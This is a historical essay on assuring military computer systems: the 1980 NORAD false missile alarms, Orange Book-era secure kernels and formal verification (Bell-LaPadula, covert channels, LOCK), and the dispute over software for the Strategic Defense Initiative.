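At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and bomber crews received orders to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

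The command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater add that different command posts were receiving different numbers. The November alarm had been more convincing because it showed a realistic attack at every command post.

A faulty chip costing 46 cents caused the false warnings. To show that its communication lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, so 000 might become 002 or 200. On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*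 (1980), a memorandum written that day, describes the data as almost identical to the earlier false data. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, although engineers later concluded from their analysis that it was to blame.

The inquiries found that NORAD had not adequately checked its outgoing messages and could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. NORAD then added a display of these messages and changed the format of its line-checking messages. It also introduced a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a short number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a changed digit will almost always produce a different result. Whirlwind had checked its data in transit almost 30 years earlier.

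NORAD had also kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought the equipment might generate such data two or three times a year. Twelve years earlier, by contrast, the Pentagon had set a limit of one in a billion on the probability of accidental detonation.

### How serious were the false alarms?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly". They defended the order to start the bombers' engines because the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many more steps were needed before anyone could use a weapon.

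Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. He also thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the organisation that had allowed such faults to spread. Sagan's argument is the stronger one on verification, because good judgement by duty officers in peacetime is poor evidence of how they would behave in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data, which nobody had yet established.

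The two inquiries disagreed about the remedy. The senators blamed slow purchasing rules for NORAD's obsolete computers and wanted to exempt missile warning from those rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms, and blamed divided management and the order to use unsuitable machines. NORAD corrected the faults behind the alarms, but GAO reported in its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events had not stopped.

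The armed forces thus accepted strict limits on their own weapons while leaving simple gaps in the system that warned them of an attack. The sponsors' fears explain this better than technical difficulty does, since checking an outgoing message is much easier than showing that a missile has no hidden way to launch. An accidental nuclear explosion would have been a disaster for the Pentagon, and some of the pressure to prevent one came from civilian leaders, as with Kennedy's locks. In missile warning, the greater fear was of reacting too late. Until June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command was instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. New instructions, issued only after the false alarms, told him to compare NORAD's message with the sensor data first, though only "under most conditions".

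## Secrecy and mathematical proof in the Orange Book era

In the 1960s, time-sharing allowed many people to use one computer at once, and the American armed forces began to worry that a spy could copy secret files from a shared computer. Such a leak may produce no visible sign, unlike the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, which appeared on screens where officers could question them.

Before time-sharing, computers ran one job after another, and operators could keep the machine in a locked vault and remove a secret job's tapes before starting the next. With time-sharing, people worked at terminals in other rooms or buildings, and main memory held several users' data at once. ARPA paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, including a system at MIT that could serve 24 users by 1963. University users mostly wanted to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another. The armed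 forces needed more, as MacKenzie and Pottinger show using a 1967 speech by Bernard Peters of the NSA. Peters argued that designers must treat programs as hostile and stop them from reading other users' data as well as altering it.

To keep secret data from users without clearances, the military could buy a separate computer for each level of secrecy, or investigate and clear every user for the most secret data on the machine. Both options were expensive. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified missions and a few secret ones. By 1970 it wanted people without clearances to use the same computers that held the secret plans.

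### Breaking into computers

When a defence contractor proposed to sell outside customers time on a computer used for a classified aircraft project, the Pentagon discovered that it had no policy on sharing computers. In October 1967 it set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The Ware report of February 1970 proposed that the operating system label every user, terminal and file with a level of secrecy, and let people read only files at or below their own level. It warned that no existing technology could protect secrets on a computer open to users without security clearance. The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975, so few outside researchers could use it.

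Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, thought Ware's group had described the problem without offering a solution. In 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel led by the consultant James Anderson. The Anderson report estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme.

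Schell also took part in "tiger teams", which tested computers by attacking them, as red teams do now. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, recounts that on one IBM computer the team asked for the password file by name, and the computer printed it. Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and its industrial partners, had the best security design the team encountered, but the attackers could still send it a permitted request and change the request after the computer had checked it but before the computer carried it out. They then added a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, to the manufacturer's master copy of the operating system. The trap door took fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. The manufacturer unknowingly sent it to every Multics site, and could not find it even after learning how it worked. In correcting the flaws the team had reported, the manufacturer created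 a new one.

Schell concluded that repeated attacks and repairs would never make a computer secure. An attacker needs only one hole that the designer missed, and an unsuccessful attack may show only that the attackers didn't think of one that would work.

His alternative was the security kernel, a small part of the operating system that decides every request for access. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel compares the labels and grants or refuses the request. The Anderson report required this mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse completely. MITRE built a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions. If those instructions were correct, the rest of the operating system could contain mistakes or even trap doors without giving away secrets.

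### No reading up, no writing down

To prove that a kernel was secure, researchers first had to define "secure". The Air Force paid for this work too, and the most influential definition came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE. Their model consists of subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level *L*, which can be written as 0 for unclassified, 1 for confidential, 2 for secret and 3 for top secret. The two main rules are:

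- **No read up.** A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*).
- **No write down.** A subject that is reading an object *o* may write to another object *p* only if *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*o*). Bell and LaPadula called this the *-property, pronounced "star property".

Suppose a planner with secret clearance keeps bomber routes in a secret file. An uncleared clerk gives the planner a program for sorting lists. When the planner runs it, the program sorts the list but also copies the routes into an unclassified file. A program that does something useful while secretly doing something harmful is called a Trojan horse.

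| Step | No read up | No write down |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's program reads the routes (level 2) | Allowed, since 2 ≥ 2 | Does not apply |
| The program copies them to an unclassified file (level 0) | Does not apply | Forbidden, since 0 < 2 |
| The clerk reads the unclassified file | Allowed, since 0 ≥ 0 | Does not apply |

If "no read up" were the only rule, every step would be allowed and the clerk would get the routes. "No write down" blocks the copying, no matter who wrote the program or how cleverly. Offices that used paper relied on cleared staff not to copy secrets into ordinary memos, but here the planner doesn't know what the program is doing.

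The program might read the routes, close the secret file, and then write the routes from memory to a less secret file. Smith (2001) explains in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that practical systems prevented this by giving each running program its own security level and forbidding it to write to anything lower.

Both rules concern confidentiality. Taken alone, they would let the uncleared clerk overwrite a top-secret file, because writing to a higher classification level leaks nothing. They would be a poor fit for a bank, which must also prevent unauthorized changes to its records.

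The rules could also be a nuisance. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system ARPA funded in the late 1960s, used a related method that raised a file's security level to match the most secret material its author had opened during the session. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that Pentagon users would create or change a file, close it, and find that nobody else could open it.

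### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

In this model, a computer's state includes the current labels and a list of who is reading or writing what. Bell and LaPadula counted a state as secure if every access in it obeyed the rules. Under their Basic Security Theorem, a system is secure exactly when it starts in a secure state and every change it can make keeps all accesses within the rules.

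The proof is by induction. The initial state is secure. If the state after *n* steps is secure and the next change preserves the rules, the state after *n* + 1 steps is also secure. So no sequence of steps, however long, can lead to an insecure state. A kernel with 20 operations allows about 10 trillion sequences of ten operations, but the person proving it secure needs to examine only the 20 operations.

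Schell told Air Force readers that theorems of this type made a kernel's design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered. In 1985 John McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, challenged this confidence with an imaginary computer called System Z. When a user requests anything, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest security level. If a clerk requests the bomber routes, the routes become unclassified, and the clerk may read them because both are now at the same level. Every state obeys both rules, so System Z meets the theorem's definition of security even though any user can read any file.

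MacKenzie and Pottinger call it controversial whether System Z refutes the model. A defender can exclude System Z by adding a rule that labels never change while the computer is running, or that only a security officer may change them. But neither rule follows from the theorem, and the same induction would work for almost any condition on single states, sensible or not. The theorem was therefore a good way to show that a kernel kept to its rules, but it was no evidence that the rules captured what people meant by secrecy.

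### Exceptions and hidden signals

Real computers also needed exceptions to the rules. A program that manages printing must read top-secret documents, so it needs top-secret status. The "no write down" rule would then forbid it from putting an unclassified document in the queue for an unclassified printer. Designers exempted such programs and called them trusted subjects. Someone then had to show, for each one, that it never mixed up classification levels. In SCOMP, a secure computer from Honeywell, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had another 10,000.

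Even when every program obeys the rules, information can leak through covert channels, which are features of a computer that nobody intended for communication. Most shared computers prevent one user from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose the planner's Trojan horse and the clerk's program can both open the same unclassified file. To send a 1, the Trojan horse reads the file, and the clerk's attempt to write to it fails. To send a 0, the Trojan horse leaves the file alone, and the clerk's attempt succeeds. The model allows this because the Trojan horse only reads down and writes nothing. If the clerk's program tries ten times a second, it can receive an eight-character password in about six seconds.

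Programs can also signal through timing, for example by keeping the processor busy for longer or shorter periods. Other users' activity makes such signals noisy, and many channels carry information very slowly, but designers could not remove them all. Users of a shared computer compete for its memory, disks and processor, and hiding that competition can make the machine much slower. A 1976 theorem also ruled out any general procedure for certifying that a protection system is safe. Engineers building a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers settled for reducing covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

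In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed a stricter definition of secrecy, called noninterference. It requires that uncleared users see the same results from any sequence of commands as they would if every command from users with secret clearance were deleted. The locked file fails this test because the clerk's attempt to write succeeds in only one of the two cases. Noninterference therefore counts many covert channels as security violations, although it covers timing only if the mathematical description of the computer includes time. Critics objected that it restricted useful systems even more than Bell and LaPadula's rules did.

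### Years of work for a few thousand lines

SRI's most ambitious attempt at proof was the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), begun in 1973. Its specification filled 400 pages. SRI's staff did much of the work of showing that the specification satisfied their security model but much less of the work of proving that any program satisfied the specification, and in 1980 they suggested that the "P" might stand for "potentially".

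A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, concentrated on the code of a kernel for running the Unix operating system. They verified 35 to 40 per cent of it and believed they could verify the rest with enough resources, but they never did.

Autodin II was a network intended to carry messages at several levels of secrecy for the Defense Department. In 1976 the department chose a design with a security kernel and formal verification, but it did not adequately define either requirement. A dispute over what counted as a "formal specification" went to court. The programmers wrote code faster than the mathematicians could specify it, so the mathematicians derived the specification from the code. A proof about such a specification is a poor independent check, because any mistake in the program is likely to appear in the specification too. The network received its security approval two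 and a half years late, but the department cancelled it in 1982 in favour of a more conventional design that relied on encryption.

The Encrypted Packet Interface was a rare success. Its team verified a program of more than 4,000 lines with Gypsy, a specification language and set of proof tools from the University of Texas. Two researchers later used the project to estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines a day, and they thought there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one person would need between 7 and 20 years to verify SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel, if larger programs were no harder to verify per line.

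### The Orange Book

The Air Force lost interest in paying for this research before the work produced a finished system. Some of its senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and in 1976 a version of Multics with a security kernel lost its funding. Stephen Walker, then at ARPA, kept several related projects going. After moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, he promoted a different approach, in which computer companies would build security into their ordinary products and the government would evaluate the results. The Pentagon hoped this would let it buy trustworthy computers without paying for special designs.

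Walker proposed putting the evaluators in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president. The January memorandum *DOD Computer Security Evaluation Center* (Claytor, 1981) gave the NSA responsibility for evaluating computer security throughout the Defense Department. The new centre published its criteria in an orange cover in August 1983, and they became a Defense Department standard in December 1985.

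The classes resembled bond ratings, with A above B and so on. Each class included the requirements of those below it.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and can control who sees their files |
| C2 | The computer records what each user does |
| B1 | The computer enforces secrecy labels that users cannot override |
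| B2 | The labels cover the whole system, and designers look for covert channels |
| B3 | A simple central mechanism checks every access, with a convincing argument that its specification fits the security model |
| A1 | Designers use formal methods to show that the specification fits the model |

Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, explains that the drafters wanted a short list because the officials who buy computers for the armed forces are not experts in comparing security designs. An official could look up the class required for a job and choose a product from a published list. European governments later criticised this system for tying functions to evidence. A device with few security functions could not get a high rating, however thoroughly its maker had verified it.

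The labels in the B and A classes matched the military system of clearances, which most other organisations did not have. The drafters also concentrated on preventing leaks and neglected availability. Officials from several agencies complained that the criteria included no explicit protection against deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other forever, or against other ways of making a computer unusable. But popular methods for making computers more reliable tended to create covert channels. The preference for secrecy therefore partly reflected a real technical conflict, which the drafters settled in favour of the property their sponsor valued most.

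Early drafts of the Orange Book included an eighth class, A2, that required proof of the code itself. The drafters removed it in January 1983 because they considered it beyond the existing technology. A company could therefore earn an A1 rating with weaker evidence that its program matched its design. Engineers did not complete a code proof for a general-purpose kernel until seL4, in 2009.

### The dispute over design proof

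Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who created one of the leading automated theorem provers, attacked this compromise in 1985. They argued that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until someone had shown that the running program matched that design. They especially criticised projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and accused the Defense Department of authorising nonsense.

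Peter Neumann, one of the leaders of PSOS, defended proving properties of a system's design. He argued that companies change their products so often that by the time anyone has proved a whole system correct, customers are using a later version. He also argued that a proof of the code is useless if the specification is wrong. He thought checking the design was the quickest way to find serious flaws, and he valued proof more for exposing mistakes than for certifying that there were none.

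Boyer and Moore were right on the logic. Neumann was arguing about where a limited number of specialists could do the most good. That is partly a factual question, and a later project called LOCK provides some evidence.

### What proof found in LOCK

LOCK was an attempt, under an NSA contract, to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. It started at Honeywell in 1987 and continued at Secure Computing Corporation, a company formed from the same team. The work cost about $23 million up to 1992. Government contractors had to record their hours by task, so Smith, who worked for the company, could later calculate the cost of the proofs and compare it with the flaws they exposed.

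The LOCK team defined secrecy as noninterference and used Gypsy to check that the design satisfied it. This formal work added 58 per cent to the labour cost of the software responsible for security. The table shows how the team found the flaws in LOCK's separation of secrecy levels and how it divided its checking effort.

| Activity | Share of secrecy flaws found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
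| Writing the ordinary system specification | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal specification | 25% | 27% |
| Proving the design secure | 25% | 8% |
| Matching the specification to the code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

Formal work exposed 68 per cent of these flaws. The team found 50 per cent while writing the formal specification or proving the design secure, which supports Neumann. It found the other 18 per cent by comparing the specification with the code. This also supports Boyer and Moore, because the team finished that comparison for only a small part of the program, and more flaws of the same kind probably remained in the rest. The proofs appear in the table to have required very few resources, but they would have been impossible without the formal specification.

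The figures also understate the value of testing, because LOCK's managers gave it a low priority and the team never systematically tested every combination of secrecy levels. When engineers ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found that the proofs had missed numerous flaws in the separation of levels.

The successor, the Standard Mail Guard, passed e-mail between secret and unclassified networks. During a 90-day study, its developers, testers and formal specialists found about 205 flaws. The formal specialists found 39 of them, or 19 per cent, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Only 24 of the 205 concerned the separation of secrecy levels. Most of the others were ordinary malfunctions, which the formal specialists had not been told to look for.

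LOCK crashed too often for serious use. Its formal specification did not cover availability, so the design could satisfy every theorem even if the computer stopped working. The Mail Guard's engineers spent about half their development effort on reliability and speed, and tested the machine until it could run for weeks under load. The armed forces then used the Mail Guard around the world.

The first version of the Mail Guard also shows how trusted subjects could undermine a proof. The guard had to move messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, so its mail software had to bypass the rule against writing down. The proof showed only that the computer separated the levels correctly except when privileged software bypassed the separation, which was close to useless for a machine whose purpose was to bypass it safely. In later versions, the team specified how the guard itself should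 behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

Some team members also questioned whether Gypsy's proof checker was sound, and its output was too long for mathematicians to check by hand. More than 60 per cent of the team's formal text was intermediate results that the software needed to complete the proofs. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for human readers. These explained better why the design was secure, although a person might overlook a mistake that software would catch.

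### Why companies stopped trying

Secure Computing never completed an A1 evaluation of LOCK, because it was a new company and could not risk the cost. The NSA did not charge for evaluations, but a company had to support its development team for the years an evaluation took. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting the Defense Data Network, received its A1 rating in 1991, after seven years of development that included five years of evaluation. Its designers had trained the programmers and the mathematicians in each other's methods, and so avoided much of the trouble of Autodin II. They still had to write and prove each specification about three times on average. They considered a formal proof of the encryption functions beyond the state of the art and did not attempt one.

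The wording of the Orange Book caused some of the delay. When the people who wrote it compared notes, they found that they disagreed about what some of the requirements meant. The evaluators recorded each decision as a precedent, and a single decision could take years. Schaefer admits that the decisions always seemed to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". An early draft had cited IBM's RACF, a security product for mainframes, as an example of class C2, yet RACF received only a C1. Lipner recalls that the dispute centred on data left over from deleted files, while Schaefer attributes the lower rating to the fact that customers could switch off the record of users' actions.

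Lipner was also the manager who cancelled Digital Equipment Corporation's secure VAX system in 1990. The company had started planning it in 1981 and had a working prototype in 1984, but outside customers could not test it fully until late 1989. By then the kernel contained almost 50,000 statements, and the computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The product was also a time-sharing system, and the market had largely moved to workstations. The developers believed it could earn an A1 rating, and some thought there were enough buyers, but Lipner did not think there were.

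Export controls made the market smaller still. The State Department restricted foreign sales of operating systems in classes B3 and A1, and the VAX developers expected this to obstruct sales even to close NATO allies. The government had reason to restrict these sales, because an adversary's computer is harder to spy on if it is secure. But it also wanted companies to recover the cost of verification by selling to a wide market.

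American demand for A1 systems was weak too. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP machines, the first product to reach A1. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market for a B3 product, and Honeywell dropped the formal work. According to Lipner's figures, evaluators awarded 76 ratings from 1984 to 1998, of which only four were A1 and 60 were C2 or B1.

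The armed forces did not always match their requests to their needs. Schaefer recalls many contracts that specified an A1 product for an office where a B1 product would have been enough, because every user had clearance for almost everything on the computer. In another case the Air Force asked for B2, but a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. Most of the evaluation centre's own managers could not be persuaded to use the products on its list.

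Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it led researchers and companies to spend years on secrecy rules that customers never wanted. Schaefer regrets its decline and complains that companies now sell enormous, poorly tested systems and then send out urgent repairs, a cycle Schell had described in 1979. Both men had a stake in the question, since Lipner had a cancelled product to justify and Schaefer had helped write the criteria. The sales figures support Lipner's claim about demand, but they do not show that the products people bought instead were secure.

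By the early 1990s the armed forces were buying ordinary personal computers in large numbers. To prevent leaks, most organisations gave each level of secrecy its own network and moved files between networks on disks and tapes, a practice known as "sneakernet". The Pentagon had funded two decades of research on proving that systems kept secrets because it feared leaks, but that fear did not commit military buyers to using the results. They could get cruder protection by keeping the machines apart, roughly as they had done before time-sharing.

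## The dispute over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, five months before the Orange Book appeared, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to look for a way, and critics called the plan Star Wars. Nobody could specify what the missile defense software had to do as exactly as designers could for a security kernel.

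The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, by a panel that advised SDIO on computing, divides a missile's flight into three phases. In the first, the engines burn for several minutes while the missile is bright, large and fragile. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. After they re-enter the atmosphere, the defenders may have only 40 seconds.

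An attack by 1,000 missiles could release 10,000 warheads and many more decoys within minutes. The software had to detect the launches, calculate each object's path and tell warheads from decoys. It also had to assign targets to weapons in orbit and on the ground, check which shots had hit, and repeat the process for the remaining targets. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, estimates of the software's size ranged from 2 to 30 times that of the largest existing systems.

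### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned from the advisory panel on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software. He did not oppose weapons research in general, and the New York Times (1985) reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy.

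He first argued that software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, such as how often to sample a sensor and what to filter out as noise. If the Soviet Union changed its warheads or decoys on the day of the attack, some of these assumptions would be wrong. Programmers also could not know which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, or how many objects the computers would have to track, so they could not plan even for the worst case.

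Most military software has to deal with an unpredictable enemy, as SAGE did with jamming, but it usually becomes reliable through repairs made during use. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would fight one battle, too short for any repairs. The Eastport Study Group agreed that the armed forces had not yet defined what they needed, and recommended building several prototypes and hiring red teams to invent attacks. This would have exposed many wrong assumptions, but a red team can supply only the attacks it thinks of. Schell made the same complaint about trying to secure computers by breaking into them.

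Parnas next explained why tests could not make up for the missing knowledge. Continuous functions describe the behavior of bridges and most other engineering products, so a small change in the load produces only a small change in the result. Computer hardware is not continuous, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that are simple enough to test completely. A large program is neither continuous nor made up largely of such repeated parts.

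A lack of continuity does not by itself show that software cannot be relied on, because the software in a telephone exchange is not continuous either and people rely on it every day. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if testers understand the statistics of the inputs a program will receive in use, they can test a random sample and estimate how often it will fail. For missile defence, however, those statistics depend on how the Soviet Union chooses to attack. The lack of continuity is so damaging in this case mainly because testers cannot know that in advance.

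Parnas then considered three technologies that might have helped:

- **Proof.** The verified programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it made extremely unrealistic assumptions.
- **Artificial intelligence.** He distrusted programs built from experts' rules of thumb because their behaviour was hard to predict. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably distinguish a warhead from a decoy in flight, in which case there were no good rules to copy.
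- **Automatic programming.** A computer might write the program from a specification, but nobody had a specification they could trust.

The limits on size and technique were the weakest part of Parnas's case, because they described the tools of 1985. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. The 2009 seL4 proof, which covered a whole kernel, supports this claim. AI that learns from examples does not need an expert's rules, though it would need examples of the enemy's decoys. Parnas's objection about the specification is much stronger, because better tools for proving or writing programs do not reveal what an enemy will do.

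### Loosely coordinated parts

The rest of the panel concluded that the software was feasible if SDIO chose the right overall design. Contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software that coordinated them as an addition costing less than 5 per cent of the total. The panel thought the resulting systems would be impossible to build or test. It proposed dividing the satellites into small "battle groups" that would choose targets using mostly their own sensor data, while a central commander controlled permission to fire.

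The main attraction was that engineers could test one group and infer how the whole defence would perform. The Eastport Study Group compared this with the American nuclear missile force. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to succeed in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

Suppose there are 400 satellites, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. If they fail independently, between 296 and 344 of them will almost always work. But if they all run a program that mistakes a new kind of decoy for a warhead, they may all fail together, and no number of tests against the old decoys would have revealed the flaw. The panel proposed buying hardware and software from different companies. It also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes,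 which would weaken this protection.

The panel estimated from a preliminary analysis that, while the missiles' engines were burning, satellites choosing targets independently would need only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had released the analysis or its assumptions. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If 1,000 weapons each fire once at a randomly chosen missile out of 1,000, and every shot destroys its target, they will destroy about 632 missiles. A coordinated system would need only 632 shots, so random choice requires 58 per cent more. Satellites that fired at the nearest missiles should do better, and 20 per cent may have been right, but outsiders could not check it.

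Less communication could also make each part more complicated, since a battle group working alone would have to track more objects and recognise decoys. The panel admitted that some coordination would be valuable later in the warheads' flight, to prevent too many from reaching the same area. This coordination would be difficult to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulation.

### A defence that lets some warheads through

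Parnas judged the plan by Reagan's stated aim. SDIO replied that it had never promised a leakproof shield, and the Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect". On this view, the first defences needed only to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed.

An example from the Office of Technology Assessment shows how useful an imperfect defence might be. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, one at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defenders have 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If they choose warheads at random, each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of getting through. About 250 of the targets facing one warhead will survive, and about 62 of those facing three, for a total of about 312.

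If the defenders instead protect the lightly attacked targets first, 500 interceptors save all 500 of them. The remaining 500 interceptors can save another 166, using three interceptors for each. The defence still stops only half the warheads, but 666 targets survive instead of 312.

This improvement depends on coordination. The computers must predict where each warhead will land, count the warheads approaching each target and assign interceptors in time without wasting them on decoys. The case for an imperfect defence therefore relied partly on coordination software, which the Eastport panel wanted to keep to a minimum.

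A commander who accepts some losses may still not know how large they will be. The Office of Technology Assessment defined a catastrophic failure as performance at 10 per cent or less of what was expected, so a defence expected to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. The Office judged that there was a significant probability of such a failure the first time the system was used in a war. It gave no figure, saying only that the probability was large enough to take seriously. Jarrell (1989), writing for the Heritage Foundation, called the Office's conclusions about the software incorrect.

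SDIO replied that the armed forces had already deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system without testing either as a complete system. Minuteman is a poor comparison because each missile can do its job without the others. Aegis is closer because it has to track and engage many targets at once, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered it too early to judge its success.

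### Telephones and Safeguard

Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the Senate that systems on the ground had already demonstrated most of what missile defence required. His main example was the American telephone network. Others cited Safeguard, a missile defence that the Army briefly operated in North Dakota in the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment compared all three on conditions that help to make software dependable, including these:

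| Condition | SDI | Safeguard | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used the system heavily, and misused it | No | No | Yes |
| Engineers can predict the conditions it will meet | No | No | Yes |
| Users lose little when it fails | No | No | Yes |
| Its requirements seldom change | No | Yes | Yes |
| It builds on earlier systems that engineers understand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its developers follow a disciplined process | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

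People who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first, even after rigorous tests. Their software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered service. The network could keep working despite these errors because it routed calls around a failed exchange while engineers made repairs, and callers who were cut off could dial again.

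Safeguard's engineers built on anti-aircraft and missile defences that went back to the gun directors of the Second World War. They installed a test version on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, and fired missiles at it one or two at a time. The tests showed that they had prepared the software for the wrong faults. Because they had planned for changes, they could correct this in a few weeks by altering about 10 per cent of the code.

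Safeguard was good evidence that engineers could write software for defending a small area against missiles in the last part of their flight. But it was never used in battle, had no weapons for attacking missiles as they rose, and was not designed to recognise the decoys expected in later decades.

Both sides also cited the space shuttle. The Eastport panel pointed out that errors in the shuttle's software had delayed launches but had never affected the critical code for ascent and descent. The Office of Technology Assessment described one delay that was caused by a safeguard against failures. Four of the shuttle's computers ran the same program and voted on the results, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Before an early flight, the backup could not synchronise with the other four.

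### The standing of computing experts

In *Arguments that Count*, Slayton recounts that the government's leading science advisers in the 1950s knew missile defence would need fast computers. They had no way to analyse the risks of those computers, so they used physics to assess radars and missiles instead. Advisers could analyse the risks of complex software with authority only decades later, after computing had become an established science. Computer specialists were already among the many scientists who opposed missile defence in the late 1960s, and were again in the 1980s, according to *Who Speaks for Science?*, an R&D World report on one of Slayton's talks.

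Even in the 1980s, computer experts could not support their predictions with accepted mathematical rules, as physicists could. Slayton's *Disciplining Technopolitics* finds that they made their case persuasive by appealing to common sense. Parnas relied partly on his own experience, writing that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. The Eastport panel had no proof that its design would work either. It complained that software experts could not support their judgements with hard figures, so managers might ignore their warnings to make a definite saving on hardware.

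### Simulation in place of a test

By June 1987 SDIO had committed, or soon expected to commit, about $276 million to coordinating the defence and to the necessary computing. The Office of Technology Assessment found that $78 million of this was for simulations and better ways of running them. Only $4.6 million was for proving programs correct, $3.1 million for systems that keep working after a fault, and $2.5 million for new methods of developing software.

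SDIO also planned a National Test Bed, where engineers could run the software against simulated attacks. Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, but they could not do this for a nuclear battle. The simulated Soviet forces would also use only the tactics that American analysts had imagined. Repeated failures would have been good evidence against the software, but successes would have been much weaker evidence for it.

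The Eastport panel saw a use for formal verification in the code that controlled permission to fire and the code that protected communications. The properties this code needed were close to those the armed forces had already tried to assure in nuclear weapons and secure computers. A proof of this code could have given good evidence that the defence would not fire without authority, but almost no evidence that it would stop an attack.

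A sponsor that cannot verify the property it most wants may also settle for a different one. SDIO aimed to make Soviet planners uncertain, which depended on what they believed about the defence as well as on how it would perform. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a president and Congress might reasonably decide that software which had passed every peacetime test was good enough to deter an attack. If it did, the software would never be used in battle, and nobody would learn whether it worked there.

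Parnas complained that SDIO was too involved in promoting the programme to assess the research fairly, and that every member of its computing panel stood to profit if the work continued. The panel showed that it was willing to give unwelcome advice when it criticised SDIO's contractors, but it did recommend more research.

The Soviet Union collapsed before SDIO had deployed any of these weapons, so neither Parnas's prediction nor the panel's design was ever tested in battle. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and turned it mainly towards ground-based defences against smaller attacks.

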